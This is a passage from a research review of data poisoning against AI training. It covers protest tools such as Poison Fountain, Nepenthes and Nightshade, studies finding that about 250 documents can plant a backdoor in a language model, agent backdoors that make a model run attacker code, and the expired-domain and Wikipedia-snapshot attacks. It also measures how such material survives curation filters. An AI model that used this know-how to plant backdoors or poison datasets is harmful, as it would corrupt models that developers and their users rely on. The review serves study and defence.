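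The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining 32% of documents may be sound, or may contain errors that all three annotators missed. Either way, a substantial part of the "poison" is probably ordinary, usable material.

The team also gave the annotators' instructions to six language models, whose agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The best model, Kimi-K2, was right about 80% of the documents, while a checker that called every document defective would be right about 68%. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of the documents, close to the correct share, but often flagged the wrong ones.

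The models were better at spotting invented names and false facts, which a checker can judge from a single line, than broken logic and misused APIs, which require following the whole document. All six used the same untuned prompt, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. A better model might well detect the poisoned text, but a developer would have to run it on billions of documents.

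### Wasting time and corrupting a model

A crawler trap can achieve its main purpose, using up a crawler's time and bandwidth, even if the AI developer discards every page. Poison Fountain achieves nothing unless its documents get through the curation pipeline and then change what a model learns. Crawlers do store the output of both kinds of tool, but this happens before curation.

Some makers of crawler traps also hope to damage the models trained on the pages that crawlers collect. The Nepenthes project presents its Markov text as a way to hasten model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when models train on generated material. The United Nations University's *Beyond robot txt modern anti crawler mechanisms*, which lists similar traps such as Marko and Markov-tarpit, also mentions this possibility. Neither source reports a measurement of the effect. A Markov chain reproduces the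 word patterns of its source text, so a few such pages would mostly add correct word pairs to the training data and would not repeat any false claim often enough for a model to learn it.

Errors in otherwise fluent text seem more likely to do harm, but Poison Fountain lacks Nightshade's consistency. Every defect that the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. The material that recurred was correct, such as licence text and real function names that the generator had reused from its sources. A model trained on a hundred invented baseball teams is unlikely to learn any one of them. It might still become slightly more likely to write code with reversed conditions, since many different documents could contain that kind of error.

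According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, Poison Fountain was inspired by research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to affect a model. A well-known experiment of this kind used 250 documents, but it tested a backdoor, which also depends on the samples being consistent. It gives little reason to expect that 250 documents with unrelated errors would have a noticeable effect.

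## How much poisoned data does a malicious backdoor need?

About 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, even if the model also trains on more than 200 billion tokens (usually words or parts of words) of clean text. Harder behaviours have needed far more. The number also depends on whether the backdoor has to last through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot or an agent.

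### Why ordinary test scores stay normal

During pretraining, a language model learns whatever helps it predict the next token. In a poison document, the planted response follows the trigger, so learning the link between them improves the model's predictions. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link, and the link has little effect on how the model handles them. Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger either, so the model's scores stay normal.

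*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) mathematically analyses the effect of poisoning on a toy model, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, adds a trigger of strength α and gives them the wrong label. The damage to accuracy on clean points is proportional to π². If π is one in 1,000, the damage is on the order of one in a million, because the poison shifts the neuron's output and the shift helps one class about as much as it hurts the other.

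The toy model also suggests why a few samples can be enough. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the data, the trigger strength an attacker needs is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with 100 times fewer poison samples needs a trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron can learn a new feature, it develops a trigger detector, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times stronger. Small image classifiers were also easier to attack when they learned their own features. The theory does not predict how much poisoned data a backdoor in a large language model needs, so that has to be measured in experiments.

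### About 250 documents at every model size

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

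The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the training data. Each document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. To measure the attack's success, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output had noticeably degraded.

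The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. One likely reason the number needed stayed the same is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the additional clean text in their training data.

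Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had seen, not their share of the data. In a related run, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

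The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poison samples needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poison samples for all three dataset sizes. The number needed did depend on other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate.

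*SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the data, though its attack needed more samples. In 161 fine-tuning runs, researchers tried to make a model with 4 billion parameters perform a hidden tool call, which is an action an agent takes without being asked. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poison samples. Even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than that of Souly and colleagues, who used a hundredfold range. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthened the poison.

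### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours would follow the same rule.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program that the attacker controlled. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that issue commands on a computer. The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or ordinary-looking text that could occur naturally on the target's own machine.

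These results are for the largest model after all its training. Success means the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Poison documents | Trigger | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Ordinary-looking text | 0% |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | Rare string | 10.5% |
| About 500,000 | Ordinary-looking text | 92.7% |

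The first three rows come from single training runs, and random variation probably explains why 50,000 documents did worse than 2,500. The 92.7% is also less reliable for an attacker than it looks, since only about half of the individual attempts succeeded. At both smaller sizes, 250 documents failed with either trigger.

So 250 documents is not a universal threshold, but these results don't suggest that larger models are safer. With half a million poison documents and the ordinary-looking trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and nobody has yet tested whether a harder backdoor also needs a near-constant number of documents as the clean data grows. The way the poison is written also matters a great deal, as the same quantity in a different form had a success rate of only 3.2% in the 4-billion-parameter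 model.

A more complicated trigger also requires more poison samples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten phrases, all of which had to be present. The number of samples needed grew with the number of phrases, and most attacks with ten phrases fell short even with 10,000 samples.

### Whether backdoors last through later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. This later training usually uses cleaner data, so it could in principle remove a backdoor.

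Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this for poison planted in pretraining, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then turned the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to give the model false beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas.

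All but one of the attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The exception was the attack on safety, which left models no more willing to answer harmful requests than clean ones. In the gibberish attack, some models produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger and behaved normally without it. This attack persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the data.

Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor with half a million documents, and clean training made it usable instead of removing it. Its success rate averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. The rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

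Other backdoors have weakened or disappeared:

- Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor in Pythia by training the model to answer German questions in English.
- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that an attacker had planted during supervised fine-tuning and that had worked more than 90% of the time.
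- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut an agent backdoor's success from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning then left it at 44% and 55%.

These experiments differ in too many ways to yield a general rule. The success with Pythia is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about unknown backdoors because the researchers knew what they had planted and trained directly against it. Safety training may similarly remove a backdoor for harmful requests, because every developer trains models to refuse such requests. Developers are less likely to have training data that happens to counter an unusual behaviour. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but they did not put their main 250-document models through realistic later training,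 so it remains unclear how little poison can leave a backdoor in a finished product.

### Images and the expired-domain attack

The best-known figure for images concerns CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the data was often sufficient to plant a backdoor. That work used datasets of 3 million images, so 0.01% would be about 300 images.

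In those attacks, the attacker could change both the images and their captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the images would work in a dataset more than 100 times larger. They trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, after replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases, and flag a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90%. These attacks targeted particular pictures and did not plant a general trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

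An attacker also has to get the poison into a dataset. LAION-400M makes this easier because its publishers distribute a list of captions and web addresses instead of images, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name has expired since the publishers made the list, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address. The new picture keeps the original caption.

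In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in the similar COYO-700M, by buying expired domains for about $60. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and monitored requests to them without serving any poison. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

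Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Someone could make a false edit just before an article is copied, and the copy would keep it even if a moderator corrected the article minutes later. Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined an estimate of how much of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this attack with Wikipedia's share of one open training dataset. They concluded that the attack alone could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset, well above the 0.1% they poisoned in their own experiments.

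After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted integrity checks. The checks compute a short code, called a hash, from each downloaded file and compare it with the original file's hash, which won't match if the file has changed. The researchers also supplied a patch that lets the most popular download tool make this comparison. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper's first version, had no hashes.

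Strict checks also discard harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, and a sample of the affected domains showed no sign of malice. Hashes cannot help if the content was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it. An attacker could poison their own web page before then or, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes, post comments on other people's pages.

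Curation raises the number of pages an attacker needs, as it does for protected images. If only a tenth of the pages survived curation, an attacker would need about 2,500 in the crawl to get 250 into the training data.

### Why 250 protest pages are not equivalent

If 250 website owners each publish a page with a different error, a model's training data contains each error once and may contain the correct version many times. The pages share no cue, so the model cannot learn a common response from them. The same applies to Poison Fountain's unrelated errors.

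What such pages could do is lower the model's general quality, and that depends on their share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models with and without random poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. They found approximately:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are fitted constants that change with model size and training time. If the clean data doubles and the number of poison pages stays the same, ε halves and the damage shrinks. The 250 backdoor documents, by contrast, kept their effect as the clean data grew.

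Random text does little harm to small models. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to the training data of models the size of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The models' prediction error on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. Larger models may be more sensitive. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), 5% noise raised a billion-parameter model's perplexity by about 14% on one test of word prediction.

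Even 5% is a very large amount of protest material. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained, 5% would be 13 billion tokens, or nearly 8 million documents as long as the poisoned ones they used. Nobody appears to have measured whether the fluent errors in a poisoned text feed do more damage per page than random tokens.

Protesters can coordinate without making their pages look alike. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles and shared only the link between trigger and behaviour. Protesters could also coordinate without a trigger by repeating the same false claim on many sites. This would resemble the false-belief attack that Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested, which persisted in finished chatbots but used 100 million tokens of poison.

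Nightshade's poisoned images are also coordinated, yet it needed more of them as the number of clean images grew. This is probably because they must outweigh the huge number of accurate pictures from which a model learns a word like "dog", whereas a rare trigger has almost no clean examples to outweigh.

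## How much protest material has reached training data?

Very little protest text has reached public training data, as far as anyone has measured, and nobody appears to have counted protest images. Zhang and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have searched a released dataset for this material. They found one page from a crawler trap among more than 443 million documents.

That search covered one trap and two monthly crawls, so the rest of the answer depends on evidence from earlier stages. Protest material can affect a model only if someone uses a tool and publishes the output, a crawler collects it, a curation pipeline keeps it, and a developer trains on it. The largest numbers are for the first of these stages and are the weakest evidence about training.

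### Downloads of Glaze and Nightshade

By June 2025, users had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). A later article, the University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music*, gives a total of more than 13 million downloads in over 160 countries.

Most of these were probably downloads of Glaze, which does not target base models. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* quotes Ben Zhao as saying that Glaze had five million downloads in its first 21 months, and gives a newer count of almost seven million. If the newer count dates from about the same time as the Cambridge total, Nightshade accounted for roughly two million downloads.

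A download can lead to any number of protected images, including none. Some people try a program once, and others download each new version. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who uses both tools on every piece, told Scientific American that protecting a single image can take hours, so an artist with an ordinary computer may protect only a few. But *Nightshade*'s makers were discussing its use with companies in several creative industries, and a company could use one copy to protect its whole catalogue. Some artists don't need a download. Fu describes WebGlaze, a free web service that the Chicago group set up for artists whose computers could not run Glaze.

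The download total gives little indication of how many protected images were published. If one download in 100 led to one published image, 13 million downloads would have produced 130,000 protected images. If every download led to ten, the total would be 130 million. In a collection the size of MONET's 2.9 billion raw image-caption pairs, those images would make up 0.004% or 4.5% respectively, assuming that crawlers found all of them. The slow processing makes the higher figure less likely, but there is no good evidence for any particular number in between.

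The total also matters much less for Glaze than for Nightshade. Glaze can work if a fair share of the few pictures an imitator collects are protected, even if protected images are rare on the web as a whole. Nightshade images, however, must number about 2% of a concept's clean pictures in a base model's training data. Even 130,000 images could be enough for some rare concepts if artists concentrated on them, but they would achieve little if spread over thousands of concepts.

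### No census of protected images

There appears to be no published count of protected images in any public dataset. Researchers who study these images usually make their own. Martin and colleagues, for example, based their main analysis on 36 images. These were four versions of nine pictures: the original, one altered by Glaze, one by Nightshade and one by both.

One obstacle is that protected images carry no label, as *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing Glaze's changes, points out. A detector could replace the label, and the University of Cambridge reports that one called LightShed identified Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in tests. But protected images may be so rare that even a very good detector would mostly flag clean ones. In a set of 400 million images, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.02% would flag about 80,000 clean images, while the set would contain about 18,000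 protected ones at the lower of the two shares estimated above.

The amount of protest material in a dataset also depends on the dataset's age. Glaze came out in March 2023, and by then, as Shan and colleagues acknowledged, developers had already downloaded many established artists' work from sites such as ArtStation and DeviantArt. Artists cannot alter those copies. LAION-400M is a partial exception. If an artist has put a protected copy at an image's old address, anyone who downloads the dataset's images now will receive that copy, unless a hash check rejects it.

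Artists also have little control over what developers scrape. Shan and colleagues note that artists do not know which sites developers will scrape, or when. The researchers expected Nightshade to work even if crawlers collected only a small part of what artists had posted.

### What Reddit reveals about deployment

The text tools are easier to trace, in part through what people post about them. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dated November 2022 to mid-June 2026. A language model identified 3,312 that described an action against AI, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

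Only 151 of these posts, or 4.6%, were about data poisoning, and 59 of the 151 came from Poison Fountain's own community. Another 64 were about crawler traps. Zhang and colleagues counted most posts about Nightshade as "image cloaking" because the tool alters pictures. The figure for poisoning would be much higher if it included those posts.

Even 151 overstates how many people were poisoning anything, because a post counted as an action if it proposed or announced one, asked how to use a tool, or discussed a tool in substance. To examine actual use, the researchers read 465 threads, including comments, that mentioned any of nine tools. In 57 of them, someone claimed to have deployed a tool. Such claims appeared in about a quarter of the 45 threads on Poison Fountain and a tenth of the 252 on Nightshade. More than three-quarters of the Nightshade threads contained scepticism about the tool.

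These numbers come only from Reddit and depend on what people choose to disclose. Artists also organise on X and Discord, which the study did not cover, and an owner who installs a trap need not tell anyone. New tools also keep appearing. Six weeks after the Reddit data ended, Foley (2026), in *This free font "poisons" AI*, reported on ShieldFont, a free typeface intended to pollute unauthorised training.

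Blocking crawlers appears to be far more common than protest poisoning. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. About 106,000 sites (10.6%) disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot entirely, and 9.5% disallowed CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, entirely. Among the thousand most popular sites, a quarter disallowed GPTBot.

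### What Common Crawl has stored

Common Crawl publishes its archived pages and an index of them, so researchers can check exactly what its crawler collected. It is also the main public source of text for training language models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that datasets derived from it made up more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the first Llama models.

Zhang and colleagues gathered 173 candidate endpoints (public web addresses where a tool serves its output) from Reddit and kept the eight that community members had disclosed as serving generated content. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had archived from those eight between January and June 2026, and counted only pages whose content they could verify.

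Three of the eight had tool output in the archive:

| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Public Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built Markov-chain trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's trap reuses a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contain only 55 distinct documents. One page appeared at 13 addresses.

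The other five endpoints failed for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers. Another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so the archived copy lacked it. A third returned only rate-limit messages, and a fourth served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent Poison Fountain deployment.

The developers of the three tools ran all three endpoints that Common Crawl had captured, so the study contains no confirmed example of an ordinary website owner's poison reaching the archive. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are also very few for a project that aims to send out a terabyte a day.

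But the true total is higher than 564. Zhang and colleagues also checked the documentation and code-hosting sites of Iocaine's developer, and found another 4,353 distinct documents of generated text. They left these out of the main count because no post in their data had disclosed either site. So 88.5% of the tool output they found came from places their Reddit search would have missed.

When a participating website forwards a crawler to Poison Fountain, the archive files the result under that website's own address, with nothing to identify the feed. Searching for the poison by its content does not solve this problem. A search for known errors fails because the feed's confirmed errors never recurred. Zhang and colleagues also tried flagging any name in a program that did not appear in a large reference collection of real code. This wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names, because real software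 contains many names that a reference collection lacks.

Common Crawl also probably collects less from some traps than other crawlers do. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, according to research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite. An owner who wants to trap only crawlers that ignore robots.txt can use that file to disallow the trap, which will keep Common Crawl out. The public Nepenthes maze has no rule disallowing crawlers.

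### One page in FineWeb

A page in Common Crawl still has to pass curation before it reaches training data. FineWeb, a large public dataset of English text, is a filtered and deduplicated version of Common Crawl's monthly crawls up to June 2025, so it cannot include any of the captures from 2026. Of the three endpoints, only the Nepenthes maze had pages in the archive early enough, with 53 captures in four crawls during 2025.

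Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from two of those four crawls, which accounted for 36 of the 53 captures, and found one maze page. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page's Markov-chain nonsense as English with 0.985 confidence. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from.

One page is also about what the researchers' own tests predicted. They had rebuilt FineWeb's pipeline and run the maze pages archived in 2026 through it, and 3.0% survived. The crawl in which they found the page held 34 of the captures:

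34 captures × 0.03 = 1.02 pages

The agreement is reassuring but only weak evidence. If each of the 36 captures had an independent 3% chance of surviving, the researchers would have found exactly one page about 37% of the time and none about 33% of the time. One survivor out of 36 is compatible with a true survival rate between about 0.1% and 14%. The two crawls they did not search held the other 17 captures, which at a 3% survival rate would add half a page on average.

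The page was probably short as well. In the researchers' tests, a typical Nepenthes page had about 700 characters of text, or roughly 170 tokens, after software removed the menus and links. The poison documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors averaged nearly 1,700 tokens.

### What the 2026 crawls could add

Protest tools have become more common since FineWeb's crawls ended, so a dataset built from the 2026 crawls should contain more of their output. Multiplying the number of documents that Common Crawl stored by the survival rates that Zhang and colleagues measured gives a rough estimate. They measured these rates on rebuilt versions of the pipelines for FineWeb and C4, an older public dataset.

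| Source | Documents stored | Expected to pass FineWeb | Expected to pass C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 495 | 15 (3.0%) | 30 (6.1%) |
| Blogger's trap | 55 | 38 (69.1%) | 35 (63.6%) |
| Poison Fountain, text only | 4 | fewer than 1 (13.0%) | 2 (50.8%) |
| Iocaine developer's sites | 4,353 | 0 (0.0%) | 165 (3.8%) |
| Total | 4,907 | about 53 | about 233 |

The first two rows use rates for the archived pages themselves. The Poison Fountain rates come from text the researchers collected from the feed in August 2026. The Iocaine rates come from a copy they ran locally, so the last row in particular could be wrong if the developer's sites are set up differently. The estimate leaves out ten archived Poison Fountain documents that contain code.

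The blogger's trap contributed only 55 documents, but it would supply most of the pages that pass FineWeb's filters because its page format happens to suit them. The amount of protest text in a future dataset may therefore depend more on a few sites whose pages suit the filters than on how much text all the tools produce in total.

### Private crawlers and code repositories

AI companies also run their own crawlers, but do not publish what these fetch or what the companies keep. Common Crawl may be a poor guide to this material. It made 704 captures from the three disclosed endpoints in six months, whereas OpenAI's GPTBot sent 151 million requests in five months to Silvers's fictitious company website alone.

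If OpenAI kept one in every 100,000 pages GPTBot requested from that site, it would have about 1,500 documents, far more than either total in the table. It may well have kept none, since a company can easily limit how many pages it accepts from one site. No public evidence shows how many it kept.

AI developers collect most of their training code from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, so a poisoned program on an ordinary web page is less likely to end up in a code dataset. Slopinator gets around this by uploading Poison Fountain's code to GitHub.

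Once on GitHub, the code would have a good chance of surviving filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of the files passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. By contrast, about 3% of captured pages from the Nepenthes maze would remain in FineWeb. But the code would reach the filters only if the dataset's builders selected those repositories. Nobody seems to have counted how many poisoned repositories exist, and the Reddit posts mention Slopinator only twice.

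Training, the final stage, is the least visible. A developer who uses FineWeb may take only part of it, mix it with other sources and repeat some documents more than others. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether any model had trained on the page they found. Most available web text is older than the tools, since Common Crawl goes back to 2008 and Nepenthes and Iocaine only to January 2025. A developer who combines many years of crawls therefore dilutes any recent poison.

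### How this compares with harmful amounts

The measured amounts of protest text are far too small to lower a language model's general quality. The two crawls that Zhang and colleagues searched contributed over 443 million documents to FineWeb. If the six crawls from 2026 yield text at the same rate, they will produce about 1.3 billion documents, and the estimated 53 protest pages would be about one in 25 million. In experiments with random noise, a 5% share, equivalent to about 66 million of those documents, had only a slight effect on small models and a moderate effect on a billion-parameter model.

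This conclusion holds even if Zhang and colleagues missed almost everything. If the true amount were a thousand times larger, it would still be only 0.004% of the documents. Fluent errors might do more harm per page than random noise, but they would have to be enormously more harmful to matter at that level. The argument is weaker for code, where survival rates are high and the number of poisoned files is unknown. It does not apply to images, because no comparable measurement exists.

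Planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, and the C4 estimate of about 233 protest pages is close to the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes. The protest pages could not have that effect, because they contain no shared trigger or planted response, and most of them are short strings of words and links. Still, a few individuals' websites put thousands of generated pages into Common Crawl within months, and ordinary filters would probably keep a few hundred of them, about as many consistent documents as an attacker might need.

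## Do text and code filters remove protest material?

Public filters remove most text from crawler traps and about half or more of Poison Fountain's text, but they let through almost all of its code. They filter documents by form, such as language, length, punctuation and repetition, and don't check whether a claim is true or a program works.

Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt four public curation pipelines and ran the output of three tools through them. They did not test AI companies' private pipelines, which may have checks that the public ones lack.

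### The four pipelines

The oldest of the four produced C4, a dataset introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). It keeps only lines that end with closing punctuation, such as a full stop. It drops pages that are very short, contain a word from a list of obscenities, appear to include computer code or are not clearly English. It also removes any three-sentence passage that has already appeared.

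Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a longer sequence of filters. Their software blocks known adult sites, extracts the main text and keeps pages that a classifier rates as English. It then applies rules about repetition and the mix of words and symbols, taken from the filtering of training data for Gopher, an earlier language model. It also applies most of C4's rules and three new ones, and searches for near-duplicates. To find the new rules, the team trained small models on differently filtered data and kept the rules that most improved benchmark scores.

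In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that they filtered pages for DCLM-baseline with similar rules, then scored every remaining page with a trained classifier and kept only the top 10%.

The fourth pipeline, for the code model StarCoder2, discards files with very long lines, too few letters or signs of automatic generation, and removes near-duplicates. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), its developers also selected files by licence, honoured opt-out requests and scanned for malware. The scan removed 59,442 files (0.009% of the total). It checks files against signatures of known malicious programs, so it would not flag an ordinary program with a reversed condition.

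Three of the datasets built with these pipelines are older than the text tools. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, DCLM-baseline from crawls before 2023, and StarCoder2's code from September 2023. For these three, the tests show how the filters would treat new material, not what the released datasets contain.

### Survival rates

Zhang and colleagues included genuine material for comparison, because a low survival rate means little if most ordinary pages also fail. They took 1,904 raw responses from six Common Crawl archives of 2026 and 2,000 raw files from 104 GitHub repositories. They also sampled 2,000 documents each from two already curated collections, FineWeb and The Stack, which contains code. Because most of Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, they added 2,000 genuine documents of that kind from seven open-source projects, matched for length.

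The protest material consisted of 968 text documents and 1,003 code documents from Poison Fountain, 2,000 pages from Iocaine, and two sets of 2,000 pages from Nepenthes. One Nepenthes set used a Markov chain trained on old books, and the other used one trained on web text.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
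| Nepenthes (books) | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% | – |
| Nepenthes (web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% | – |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Raw GitHub files | – | – | – | 95.0% |
| The Stack | – | – | – | 95.3% |

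FineWeb's filters removed Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4's removed both at about the same rate. Among raw crawl pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text survived both pipelines at a higher rate than the raw crawl as a whole, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the crawl is English and the pipelines discard the rest.

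The DCLM-baseline column is weak evidence about poison, because this pipeline discards nearly everything, including 98.8% of the documents already in FineWeb. The 0.1% of Poison Fountain that it keeps is a single document, and the 0.2% of the raw crawl is three or four pages.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pages that Common Crawl had stored. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain passed. The archived Nepenthes pages survived at rates within a few percentage points of those in the table, including 5.9% under DCLM-baseline.

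### Why flawed code passes

Poison Fountain's code looks like working code. A parser accepted 99.7% of it as valid syntax. In 3.0% of its documents, the code imported something the checker could not find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. Among its Python documents that used the standard library, 3.4% referred to a name the library does not contain, compared with 3.8% for genuine code. These checks go further than StarCoder2's own filters, but even they would not separate Poison Fountain's code from genuine code.

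The 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain's code and raw GitHub files could be due to chance in samples of this size. Filtering also barely changed the proportion of flawed code. Among the documents the team had checked by hand, 66.5% had a defect before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that remained afterwards.

This result assumes that the code reaches public repositories, which the study did not test.

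### Why flawed text often fails

A single Gopher rule, which discards pages where too many of the "words" are numbers or symbols, accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, whether or not it is accurate. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text that resembled documentation and only 0.3% of the genuine documentation. C4 has no such rule and kept about half of each.

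Most of the Poison Fountain text that survives FineWeb must therefore not be documentation. If 82% of the text is documentation, as in the team's sample of 50 documents, the other 18% would have to survive at a rate of about 65% for the overall survival rate to be 13.0%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that false news stories and other ordinary prose pass FineWeb quite easily.

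The text documents that passed filtering were no more accurate than the rest. FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 documents that the annotators had checked, and 23 of those 27 (85.2%) contained a defect, compared with 69.6% before filtering. The increase could be due to chance because so few documents remained. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this text, so its effect after filtering is unknown.

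Tests of a newer pipeline gave similar results. The form and language checks for *Olmo 3* keep 15.1% of raw documents, before duplicate removal and quality scoring. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports a simulation with the same family of filters, in which researchers replaced the comments on web pages with short planted texts. After text extraction, 5.5% of these pages survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers did not consider the difference significant. However, the planted texts averaged fewer than 40 words, so most of each page's content was genuine.

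### Why most trap pages fail

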